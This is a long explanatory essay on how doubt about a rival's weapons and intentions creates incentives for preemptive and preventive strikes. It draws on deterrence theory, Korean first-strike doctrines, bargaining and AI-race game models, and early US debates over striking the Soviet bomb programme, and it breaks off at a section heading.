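# How doubt about a rival's technology and intentions creates incentives to strike first

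## First strikes, deterrence and three kinds of doubt

A first strike is an attack that a state makes before its rival attacks. Governments have planned such strikes, and sometimes carried them out, without knowing whether the rival's weapon worked, what the rival meant to do with it, or who had ordered the hostile act they wanted to respond to. Most of the theory comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Officials and scholars have since applied it to smaller nuclear programmes, cyberattacks and, most recently, the competition to build advanced AI.

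Under its Kill Chain plan, South Korea would destroy North Korean missiles before launch. It aims to detect, identify, decide and strike in less than thirty minutes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, in *South Korea's Revitalized "Three-Axis" System*. Suppose surveillance aircraft detect several missile launchers leaving their shelters in North Korea. The crews may be on exercise, scattering because their government fears an attack, or about to fire on Seoul, and these could look much alike from the air. If South Korea's president waits to be certain, a missile may already be in flight, but a strike on launchers that were only on exercise would start a war with a nuclear-armed state.

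### Deterrence and the forces that survive

Hostile states mostly do not attack each other, and the usual explanation is deterrence, which means dissuading an enemy from attacking. The South Korean defence ministry's *2020 Defence White Paper* gives the standard definitions of two forms of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to retaliate, so that the enemy expects to lose more than it would gain by acting. Deterrence by denial means acquiring the ability to keep the enemy from reaching its objective, so that it gives up the plan.

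A line of algebra shows how the two differ. Say an attacker values success at G and gives itself a chance s of succeeding. It expects, with probability r, to suffer retaliation that costs C, and it expects V from leaving things as they are. The attack looks worthwhile when

sG − rC > V.

Missile defences and hardened shelters deter by denial, because they lower s. A bigger or more credible retaliatory force deters by punishment, because it raises C or r. All the letters stand for what the attacker believes, so even a powerful force does not deter an attacker who does not know about it or does not think the defender would use it.

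Punishment fails if the attacker can destroy the retaliatory force on the ground. In the early 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, kept its aircraft and bombs at a few crowded airfields, and planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack would wipe them out. Some proposed protecting the bombers better, and others proposed launching them first if a Soviet attack looked imminent. President Eisenhower observed that a commander could recall bombers already in the air but might never get them off the ground if he waited. A vulnerable force therefore gives the enemy a reason to attack it and its owner a reason to use it early.

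The remedy is a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. In the late 1950s the US Navy argued that a small number of missiles on submarines would deter as well as a much larger number on land. Submarines would also give leaders time to decide, because waiting would no longer mean losing the chance to launch.

Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to shape the idea, worried that fear of a surprise attack could itself cause one. He cared less about whether arsenals were equal than about what the weapons could hit. He argued that weapons able to destroy the other side's forces make a crisis more dangerous because they give each side a reason to strike quickly, and that weapons useful only for destroying the other side's society are, perversely, safer. Critics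 replied that a government confident that nobody will escalate to nuclear war may feel freer to start smaller wars.

### Preemption and prevention

First strikes come in two kinds. Preemption is striking because the attacker believes that the other side's attack is imminent; the proposal to launch the American bombers on warning was a plan for preemption. Prevention is striking because the attacker expects the other side to become more dangerous later, though no attack is imminent. Some historians put Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 under this heading. Many Japanese leaders thought war with the United States inevitable, and an American embargo was wearing down their armed forces, so they preferred to fight soon. In the terms used above, V was falling with every month of peace. (Other historians blame Japanese domestic politics and psychology rather than any calculation about decline.)

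Officials often describe preventive strikes as preemptive, and the law gives them a reason to. In a legal review of South Korea's missile strategy, the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, describes the use of force against an incoming attack as "anticipatory self-defense" and says international lawyers accept the concept well. But the Council on Foreign Relations reports that military experts generally consider Kill Chain lawful only on certain conditions, including clear and irrefutable evidence that a North Korean strike is imminent. Most lawyers hold that preventive war is illegal without United Nations approval, so a government that wants to fight one has a strong incentive to find an imminent threat. The Bush administration presented the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly as preemption, and Israeli officials used the same word for their attack on Iran in June 2025, though both fit the definition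 of prevention better.

Some of the blurring is honest, because "imminent" is a judgement about somebody else's plans, and a leader can sincerely get it wrong. People also use the word for the weapon as well as the attack. A rival a few weeks from finishing a bomb is about to gain a capability, which is not the same as being about to attack. But a frightened cabinet may see little practical difference if it believes that the finished bomb would make the rival too dangerous to attack.

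### What a government may not know

A government usually lacks the facts it needs to tell whether a first strike would be preemption, prevention or a blunder. The missing facts fall into three categories.

Doubt about readiness concerns whether a capability exists, works and could be used now. A successful test may not resolve it, because a state can have a warhead that explodes and a missile that flies but still be unable to deliver the warhead intact. South Korea's 2022 defence white paper left open whether North Korea could do this with its intercontinental missiles. The Korea Daily reported in *South Korea's 2022 Defense White Paper calls North an 'enemy'* that the ministry would not say whether Pyongyang had the technology for a warhead to survive re-entry into the atmosphere, only that the question needed further analysis.

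Intent is what a state means to do with its capability, now or after it has grown stronger. Satellites can count launchers but cannot show how the state plans to use them. Future intent is the harder question because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power (the commitment problem), so even a sincere promise may not reassure its rival.

Attribution means finding out who carried out an act and on whose orders. Doubt about attribution matters most in cyberspace, where an intruder can work through other people's machines, and least when a missile rises from a known site. Even then, an observer may not be able to tell whether the capital ordered the launch or a commander acted on their own initiative.

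The doubts compound. The officers watching those launchers do not know whether the missiles carry nuclear warheads or what the crews have orders to do. Even if they learned more about the warheads, they would still not know the orders.

### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

Doubt about intent has the largest literature, which begins with the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. Even when no state wants war, the measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, because they cannot be sure of its purpose. They arm in response, which confirms the first state's fears.

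In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. He called the world "doubly dangerous" when attack has the advantage and the postures look alike, because a state that wants only to be safe then has reason to behave like an aggressor. When defence has the advantage and the postures look different, a state can protect itself without alarming others. If defence has the advantage but the postures look alike, states still worry, though waiting is usually safe. If attack has the advantage but the postures look different, a peaceful state can at least show that it is peaceful, and states get warning of an aggressive neighbour.

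Critics object that the same tank or missile can be used for attack or defense, so an observer learns little from classing weapons as one or the other. Charles Glaser, who has defended Jervis's theory, answers that it is more useful to compare the whole military balance with and without a given weapon. John Mearsheimer, who is more pessimistic, holds that uncertainty about intentions never goes away and that prudent states will therefore always compete for power. Alexander Wendt doubts that weapons explain the fear at all. He pointed out that the United States worries more about five North Korean nuclear weapons than about five hundred British ones. His example seems to reflect something real, but it helps least with rivals that have no history of trust, which are the cases where help is most needed.

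In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how wars begin, which call for opposite policies. In the spiral model, both sides are afraid. Threats and armaments convince the rival that an attack is coming, so the right policy is to reassure it. In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy and takes concessions as a sign of weakness, so the right policy is to stand firm. Europe before 1914 is the usual example of a spiral, and Nazi Germany of a state that no reassurance would have satisfied.

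A frightened state and one preparing for conquest do much the same things. Both build missiles, hide them, harden their command posts and announce that they want peace. An offer to negotiate may come from fear or from a wish to gain time. Officials who have already decided which kind of rival they face can fit nearly any report into that belief. A government that misjudges its rival may provoke an attack by threatening a frightened state, or make one easier by conciliating an aggressor.

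A threat of retaliation raises C, the cost of attacking, but it can backfire. If the rival takes the threat as a sign that it will soon be a target, V falls too, and if V falls far enough, the rival does better by striking. Paul Huth, who studied when deterrence succeeds, concluded that the most effective policies make force less attractive without making the status quo worse for the other side, and ideally while improving it. This is sound advice for either kind of rival, but it is hard to follow with weapons that can also be used for a first strike.

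### Deliberate ambiguity

Even so, many peaceful states create doubt on purpose instead of dispelling it. This practice, called deliberate ambiguity, leaves rivals unsure about what a state has or would do.

A state can benefit from leaving rivals unsure whether it has a weapon. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, which lets it deter its neighbours without the diplomatic damage of an announcement. A weak state may let rivals suspect an arsenal that it lacks. A state can also be vague about when it would use its weapons, because naming the exact act that would trigger a response tells an enemy how far it can safely go. Secrecy also protects the weapons themselves. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, so that each could see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. Moscow refused,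 arguing that the pictures could help an attacker. The proposal would have eased doubt about intent but made both sides somewhat more vulnerable.

Ambiguity deters because a cautious enemy must allow for the chance that the weapon exists. But the same chance can invite attack if the enemy mainly fears what the weapon will do later. Iraq's ambiguity about weapons it no longer had is the best-known case of this bluff failing. Much depends on whether the weapon is ready. An enemy that is unsure about a finished arsenal usually has reason to hold back, since some of it might survive a strike. If the arsenal is unfinished, the enemy may think there is still time to destroy it.

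### Two act-first doctrines in Korea

An act-first doctrine is a standing policy that permits or plans force or sabotage in response to evidence short of an attack. North and South Korea both have one, and both describe theirs as defensive.

South Korea announced Kill Chain in 2013. It is grouped with a missile defence system and a plan for "massive punishment", under which the South would retaliate against the North's leadership. The Ministry of National Defense classifies both Kill Chain and the punishment plan as deterrence. While campaigning for president, Yoon Suk-yeol argued that the South would have no choice but to strike first once it saw that the North was about to attack. Critics called the remark warmongering, as the South China Morning Post recalled in *South Korea's risky 'Kill Chain' plans to counter North Korea nuclear threat*.

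The plan's weak point is the evidence that an attack is coming. When the Council on Foreign Relations assessed the plan, South Korea still lacked the reconnaissance satellites to identify an attack in preparation and relied on American aircraft, though it intended to launch five satellites by 2025. North Korea is meanwhile developing solid-fuel missiles, which do not need to be fueled before launch and so give the South fewer signs to detect and less time to detect them. As part of the South's response, the ministry's *Defense Innovation 4.0* plan provides for AI-based decision systems and unmanned strike systems. Acting faster does not remove the legal difficulty, because a lawful strike must be proportionate and commanders would have to estimate within minutes the harm an unfired missile would cause.

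North Korea adopted its law on nuclear forces in September 2022. The summary from the state news agency KCNA, *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022), opens by opposing all forms of war, which both a frightened state and an aggressive one would do. The 2013 law had allowed nuclear weapons for repelling an attack by a hostile nuclear state and for retaliation, BusinessLIVE (2022) reported. The new law's operative clauses also allow their use before an attack. *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts five conditions for a "preemptive" strike, though that term is slightly loose because the conditions also cover attacks already under way.

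Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, quotes a clause of the North's law that permits nuclear use once Pyongyang sees a deadly attack on its key strategic sites "on the horizon", and another that permits it for "taking the initiative in war". Attacks on the leadership also count, and NIDS, Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, notes that these attacks need be neither nuclear nor under way. The law does not define how near an attack must be or what evidence would show it. One observer quoted by BusinessLIVE called the circumstances "vague and ambiguous", and the vagueness may well be deliberate, since it leaves the South unsure which of its own moves might qualify. If an attack endangers Kim Jong Un's command of the nuclear forces, the law orders a strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan prepared in advance. Smith (2022), in *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation'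 fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, reported that experts saw in this Kim's fear of an attack meant to kill him.

The doctrines could trigger each other. North Korean law permits nuclear use if Pyongyang judges that Kill Chain is about to begin. Crews would then ready their launchers, and Kill Chain depends on detecting such preparations. A milder exchange took place in April 2022, when South Korea's defence minister affirmed that his forces were ready to strike on signs of a launch, and Kim Yo-jong, the North Korean leader's sister, soon responded with a warning about nuclear use. The North later began firing test missiles from several sites at once, which the Council on Foreign Relations interprets as an effort to complicate early warning and preemption.

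The texts may overstate the danger. Davenport finds the central tenets of the North's strategy unchanged since 2013 and doubts that a law from a largely symbolic legislature would bind Kim if he wanted another policy. Both doctrines are published threats and may serve mainly to deter. But North Korea has kept adapting to the prospect of a strike on its leaders. Its revised constitution of May 2026 allows Kim to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a command organisation, which the Institute for the Study of War, in *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), interprets as a possible answer to Kill Chain and the punishment plan. It is unclear whether he would give up that control. If he did, the officers watching the launchers would also have to find out, within their thirty minutes, whether the order had come from Kim.

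## How doubt becomes a reason to strike or to wait

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting it. The stronger state can expect 50 from fighting and the weaker one 30, so both do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his two main answers is that each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misstate it. The other is that the two sides cannot trust each other to keep to a deal.

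A government cannot settle its doubts by asking, because its rival has an incentive to misstate. If a rival could win concessions by saying it would fight, it would say so whether or not it was true, so the statement would carry no information. Telling the truth can also weaken a state's military position. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise and might have won better terms by showing the Russians how well its forces had prepared. But Fearon argues that the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and that a detailed account of the plan would have spoiled the attack.

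### The commitment problem

Governments can mistrust a deal even when neither has secrets. Suppose both know everything about each other's forces and aims, and one is growing stronger. Today it would settle for a modest share of whatever they dispute. But its rival can foresee that it will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and that no court or police force can hold it to its earlier promise.

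Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduces the result to one line. Let w be the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the increase in the rising state's chance of winning if nobody stops it. A declining state that cares enough about the future attacks when

Δ(1 − w) > w.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two states share benefits worth 100 a year, that war would destroy a fifth of them, and that the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 30% to 60%. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning and can expect 56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to expect 48 a year from fighting and will demand at least that much, leaving the declining state at most 52. The declining state therefore attacks. Because war destroys 20 a year, both would be better off with a permanent split that gave the declining state 66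 and the rising state 34. The rising state would sign such an agreement, but the declining state could not rely on it to accept 34 once it could expect 48 from war. If the rising state's chance of winning were going up only to 50%, the declining state could get 60 by waiting and would not attack. With these figures, it attacks only if that chance is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

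The declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept later, as Fearon roughly puts it. It never expects an invasion. He applies this to Germany in 1914, whose leaders dreaded the growth of Russian power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, which Vienna and Berlin thought might break up Austria-Hungary. Powell adds that a state may prefer a war now if deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

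A rising state can sometimes make itself safer by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A rising state can also pay its rival in advance. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard bargaining model and finds that higher interest on government debt makes preventive war more likely. It also finds that power shifts that are less likely but more extreme are the most dangerous.

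Preemption rests on the same arithmetic. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Powell observes that a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, no agreement can hold once striking first instead of second changes a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out agreement by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable settlements and so makes other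 disputes harder to resolve.

The motives still differ. The political scientist Levy writes that preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice. He also notes that the loss of power can be partial. A limited shift in power can prompt a limited strike, and most attacks on weapons programmes are limited strikes.

### When a suspected programme is worth striking

A government can therefore fight a preventive war even when it has no doubts about its rival. Doubt matters because states often build new power, and they can hide what they build. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, not economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, it can deter it by threatening to attack, and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret and present it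 as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence of a weapons program.

How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Take a government that suspects a rival of building a weapon, and some invented numbers. An unchecked programme would cost the government 40, and a strike that stops it would cost 10. If p is the chance that the programme is real, waiting has an expected cost of 40p, and striking pays when

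40p > 10, or p > 25%.

The government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the programme is real, so it waits. Then it sees a warning sign, such as a purchase of unusual equipment. This sign appears in 80% of cases where a programme is real and 30% of cases where the activity is innocent. Of every 100 such suspicions, 20 are correct, and 16 of those produce the sign. The other 80 are mistaken, but 24 of those produce it too. The chance that the programme is real is now 16 in 40, or 40%, and the government strikes. Although it reasoned correctly from what it knew, six in ten such strikes would hit targets where there is no programme.

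Doubt about intent, by contrast, favours waiting here. If the weapon would do the damage only if the rival meant to use it for attack or blackmail, and the government thinks this only 50% likely, the chance of a programme that is both real and hostile is 40% times 50%, or 20%. This is below the threshold, so the government waits. Doubt about whether the strike would succeed has the same effect. A strike that destroys the programme only half the time prevents damage of 20 on average if the programme is real, so the probability that it is real must exceed 50% to justify the loss of 10 from striking. But if the government fears damage of 400 from an unchecked programme, a 2.5% chance is enough to justify a strike.

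A rival chooses whether to build and takes the danger of a strike into account, which the sum leaves out. In the game that Debs and Monteiro analyse, the target first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme. The other state may or may not detect the programme, and then decides whether to attack. There are no false alarms, but a failure to detect a programme does not prove that none exists. War is possible only if three conditions hold: the weapon is worth more to the target than it costs, the power shift exceeds the cost of a preventive war, and the chance of going undetected is high enough for the target to risk building.

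Putting the 40 and the 10 into their equations, with an invented price of 4 for the programme, gives the following.

| Chance of detecting a real programme | Chance that the target builds | Chance of war | Share of wars that hit no programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 84% | 57% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 75% | 25% |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | none |

When detection is poor, the rival mostly attacks after seeing nothing, because seeing nothing does not reassure it. As detection improves, seeing nothing worries the rival less, and the target at first becomes more willing to risk building. Even so, there are fewer wars, and a larger share of them follow real evidence rather than mistaken suspicion. Debs and Monteiro prove that both trends hold generally in the model. Once detection passes about 90%, the target no longer gains by building, and the chance of war drops from about 69% to zero. These particular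 percentages deserve little weight, because such a sudden drop depends on both governments calculating perfectly.

After silence, the target in the first two rows has a 25% chance of having a programme, which is again 10 divided by 40. The target builds just often enough to keep its rival undecided. A summary of the theory in Duck of Minerva's *Causes of Iraq War Debate*, on a political science blog, draws out the other lever: for any given level of uncertainty, war becomes more likely as strikes get cheaper relative to the power shift they are meant to avoid. Better bombers can thus do as much as worse intelligence to bring about a strike on an empty building. (Debs and Monteiro use the theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.)

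In a longer version of the game, the target's rival can sometimes avoid a strike by offering concessions for as long as no sign of a programme appears. But the concessions also give the rival a new reason to attack, since a successful strike would remove the danger for some years without them. Debs and Monteiro show that the bargain can fail for this reason even when both governments care a great deal about the future.

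### How fear can spread between cautious states

Doubt about intent can also lead to a strike when neither side is rising and neither has a secret programme. Schelling described this in a 1958 paper on what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

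The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström gave this fear a precise form in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Their states choose whether to acquire weapons, but the same payoffs serve for a choice between striking and waiting. Each state has a private cost of striking, c, which covers the expense, the political damage and any moral reluctance. Its rival knows only that c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If both states wait, neither gains or loses anything. A state that strikes while the other waits gains m, and a state that waits while the other strikes loses d. If q is the chance that the other side will strike, a state does better to strike when

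(1 − q)m + qd > c.

The first term is the temptation to attack a rival that is waiting, and the second is the fear of being attacked while waiting.

Let m be 0.05 and d be 0.6, again for illustration. If nobody expected an attack, only states with a cost below 0.05 would strike, which is 5% of the possible types of state. But each side can work this out. Facing a 5% chance of attack, a state with a cost of up to 0.078 prefers to strike, which raises the chance to nearly 8%. The next step of the same reasoning raises it to about 9%, and the increases shrink until the chance settles at 11%. More than half of the states that strike would not have done so if they had been sure their rival would not attack.

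If d rises to 1.1 and nothing else changes, the series again starts at 5% but then goes to 10%, 16%, 22% and 28%. This time the steps get larger, and by the fifteenth round every type strikes, even the most reluctant, although the share of states that are actually aggressive is still one in twenty. Two governments can reason through all these rounds before either has moved a soldier.

The share of types that strike rises steeply as d approaches 1. A third strike at d = 0.9, half at 0.95, and all at 1 or above. A second-strike capability helps because it reduces d.

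Some theorists do not believe in the spiral. Fearon reports that Powell argued in 1989 that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. Fearon considers a version in which each side would attack only if it expected the other to. He finds it farfetched that two governments with such a strong shared interest in peace could not talk their way out of it. This objection is not decisive, because the small minority of aggressive types would send the same peaceful messages. Even so, Baliga and Sjöström found that if aggressive types are rare enough, an exchange of messages can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. Talk therefore matters more in their model than in Fearon's bargaining model, where announcements that carry no penalty leave the risk of war unchanged.

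### Waiting and the closing window

So far the government has had to decide at once, but often it can watch for another month. In the example of the suspected programme, the warning sign had raised the chance that it was real to 40%, and a strike carried a loss of 10. Suppose a month of surveillance would settle whether the programme was real, and a strike would then still work and carry the same loss. The government would strike only in the 40% of cases where the programme was real, so its expected loss would be 4, which is 6 less than if it struck at once. It would also never strike a programme that didn't exist.

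A closing window is a period after which a strike would no longer work or would cost far more. The rival may be about to move the work under a mountain, or finish the weapon. If h is the chance that the window closes during the month, and a real programme then does its full damage of 40, the expected cost of waiting becomes

0.4 × [10(1 − h) + 40h] = 4 + 12h.

This exceeds the loss from striking now when h is above 50%. If the window only narrows, so that a later strike is possible but brings a greater loss, waiting is still better as long as that loss is below 25.

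A government that is unsure whether a programme exists has reason to keep looking, but one that is unsure how near the programme is to completion has reason to stop looking and strike, because h may be higher than it seems. A government that thinks h is equally likely to be 20% or 90% has to treat it as 55%, which is high enough for it to strike. A rival that conceals its timetable may therefore provoke the attack it was trying to avoid, though if it announced the timetable, its enemy would know when to attack.

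Some research suggests that timing matters more than suspicion alone. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state receives imperfect information about a weaker one's progress. In that model, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. If a programme is ten years from success, the stronger state has time to learn more, and the rival's government may fall or change its mind before the programme succeeds.

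A state's chance to attack on good terms does not always shrink with time. When Japan decided for war in 1904, its navy asked for a two-week delay because its odds at sea were improving. A leader who says the window is closing is forecasting how both sides' forces will change, and that forecast deserves as much doubt as any other estimate.

### Whether better information helps

The model of hidden programmes suggests that better intelligence means fewer wars. Other models give different results, depending mostly on what a government would learn and what it could do about it.

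In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Baliga and Sjöström consider a small power that may have dangerous weapons and can refuse inspections, and a big power that must decide whether to attack. Refusal protects a small power that has no weapons, because the big power cannot tell it from one that has them. Ambiguity therefore partly substitutes for weapons and weakens the incentive to acquire them. Inspections would expose unarmed powers, which might then decide to arm, so the big power can be better off not knowing whether a small power has weapons.

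This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's finding that transparency brings peace, because the two models involve different kinds of doubt. Baliga and Sjöström's big power doesn't know whether its rival already has weapons, and would rather not attack if it does, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's model the rival may have a hidden programme, and an attack can still prevent the weapons.

Learning more about a rival can also lead to war if it reveals that the rival's aims are unacceptable. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1938, when officials were unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more, they became increasingly confident that satisfying him would take more than they were willing to concede, and they fought. Powell argues that models cannot describe this case if they assume a peaceful bargain whenever both sides know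 everything. Fearon adds that trying to inform a rival can itself be dangerous. A signal of resolve is convincing only if a less determined state would not have dared to send it, and mobilising troops meets this condition because it creates a real risk of war.

In a technology race, the relevant knowledge is how far along each competitor is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build advanced AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left always wins and deploys its system, and the less it gave up for safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. In the model, if the teams are hostile enough to one another, the race is more dangerous when they know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

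Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this set-up for two states but add luck, so the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. They use "decisiveness" to mean how strongly performance affects the chance of winning. Winning is worth 1, and if the winner's technology works safely, the loser gets 1 minus the "enmity" between the two states.

When enmity is 0.9 and even the smallest lead decides the race, the leader's chance of deploying safely in the model is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe, while one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% risk of disaster. With a lead of only 0.09, it cuts corners until the risk is 90%, because it knows the other state is close behind and would overtake it if it took more care. Public information about capabilities therefore reduces the risk in a lopsided race but raises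 it in a close one. When capabilities are secret, no state can see that the race is close, and the main danger comes from weak competitors that cut corners on safety because they assume they are behind.

Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. At 6, a state whose performance is 0.1 better wins about 65% of the time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result therefore holds only for races in which small leads matter a good deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race in which states do not know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows its own, because a state that cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it is reluctant to do so.

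Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are suggestive at best and cannot test it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States built over 1,000 by 1965. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had 4, against its own 40. Secrecy and Khrushchev's bluffing drove a race that better information might have slowed. But the launch of Sputnik, which was fully public, sped up the American satellite programme.

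In both race models the disaster is an accident, and neither lets a state attack its rival's project. A finding that secrecy makes a race safer therefore does not mean that it makes a strike less likely. Secrecy may reassure a programme's builders while alarming their enemies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's framework instead. It argues that private information and, above all, the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The post calls this war pre-emptive, though it would be preventive. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that Fearon's framework fits. If one winner gains a sudden and enormous advantage, they argue, it makes little sense to model the two sides as bargaining over how to divide what is at stake. Powell's inequality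 suggests that the post's conclusion may survive this objection, since a very large Δ leads to war in it. RAND, an American research organisation, has also built game models of the AI race.

### What the models leave out

Governments do not have the numbers this calculation needs. In the threshold example, the decision to strike depended on an initial belief of 20%. If the government had started at 10%, the same warning sign would have raised the chance to only 23%, and it would have waited. Nobody could have shown at the time which starting point was right. Officials who want a strike can get one by slightly changing a figure that will never be checked against evidence, and the calculation will look just as careful.

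The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell sketches what happens without that assumption. A faction in power may expect that fighting and winning would help it stay in office. It may then choose war even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement, because the faction would get a larger share of what remains after the war. Such a faction could strike without being mistaken about the rival's weapons or plans, though doubt about them would make the strike easier to justify to the public.

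In all of these games, a state that is attacked knows who attacked it. A state that might blame the wrong enemy has another reason to wait before retaliating, but this weakens its threat of punishment and may tempt someone to attack it anonymously. The games also mostly leave out other countries, which might join the war or punish whoever started it.

Most of the models also assume that leaders learn from what they see. Fearon, whose theory assumes that governments are rational, looked for evidence of this learning in the records of past crises. If leaders reasoned as the theory expects, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes make them think that it is stronger than they had supposed and that they are less likely to win a war. He found that leaders often revised their view of how willing a rival was to fight, but he knew of no clear case in which they revised their view of who would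 win.

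## Strikes on the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes that were considered and rejected

Between 1945 and 1964 the United States twice watched a hostile state work towards its first atomic bomb. Both times some American officials wanted to attack before the bomb was ready. They knew little about either programme, and they expected both rivals to become harder to attack each year. No president ordered a strike, though two considered the idea seriously enough to ask for plans or to argue the case in writing.

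### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project that built the American bomb, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would let no unfriendly power make atomic weapons, and that if one tried, America would destroy its capacity to make them before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, wanted to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Both men faced a commitment problem because they saw the American monopoly as temporary and doubted that any Soviet promise could replace it.

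Nobody knew how long the monopoly would last. Groves had suggested it could last up to twenty years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, but on 20 September CIA analysts were still circulating the 1953 date. A president who relied on that date and planned to strike shortly before it would have been almost four years too late.

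It is also doubtful that a strike would have worked. In May 1949 a committee of officers led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

The Soviet test and the Korean War revived the argument. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the Truman administration disowned him. Days later the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week. Probably no one in Washington knew where all the sites were.

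In April 1950 Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, and his colleagues wrote NSC-68, a strategy paper that called for a large military build-up. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States grave damage in a surprise attack. The paper considered war as one of four possible policies and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant, and that even a victory would leave the United States poorly placed to build a decent peace. NSC-68 did support preemption: if a Soviet attack was already on its way, American forces should try to strike before it landed.

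President Eisenhower took longer to settle the question. After the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, he wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of deterring Moscow indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, Americans might have to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. Powell identified the same motive for war in the cost of deterrence. In 1954 a study group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious menace. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected. Eisenhower asked his own officers what they would do, after winning, with a ruined territory that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok. He told reporters that August that preventive war was "an impossibility today",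 and the security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled it out.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), argues that government officials took the idea of preventive war much more seriously than these public rejections suggest. This makes the decision against war more informative, because the men who made it did not trust Soviet intentions and many of them expected the danger to grow. They held back because they thought the war would be terrible and might not remove the danger.

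### The missile gap

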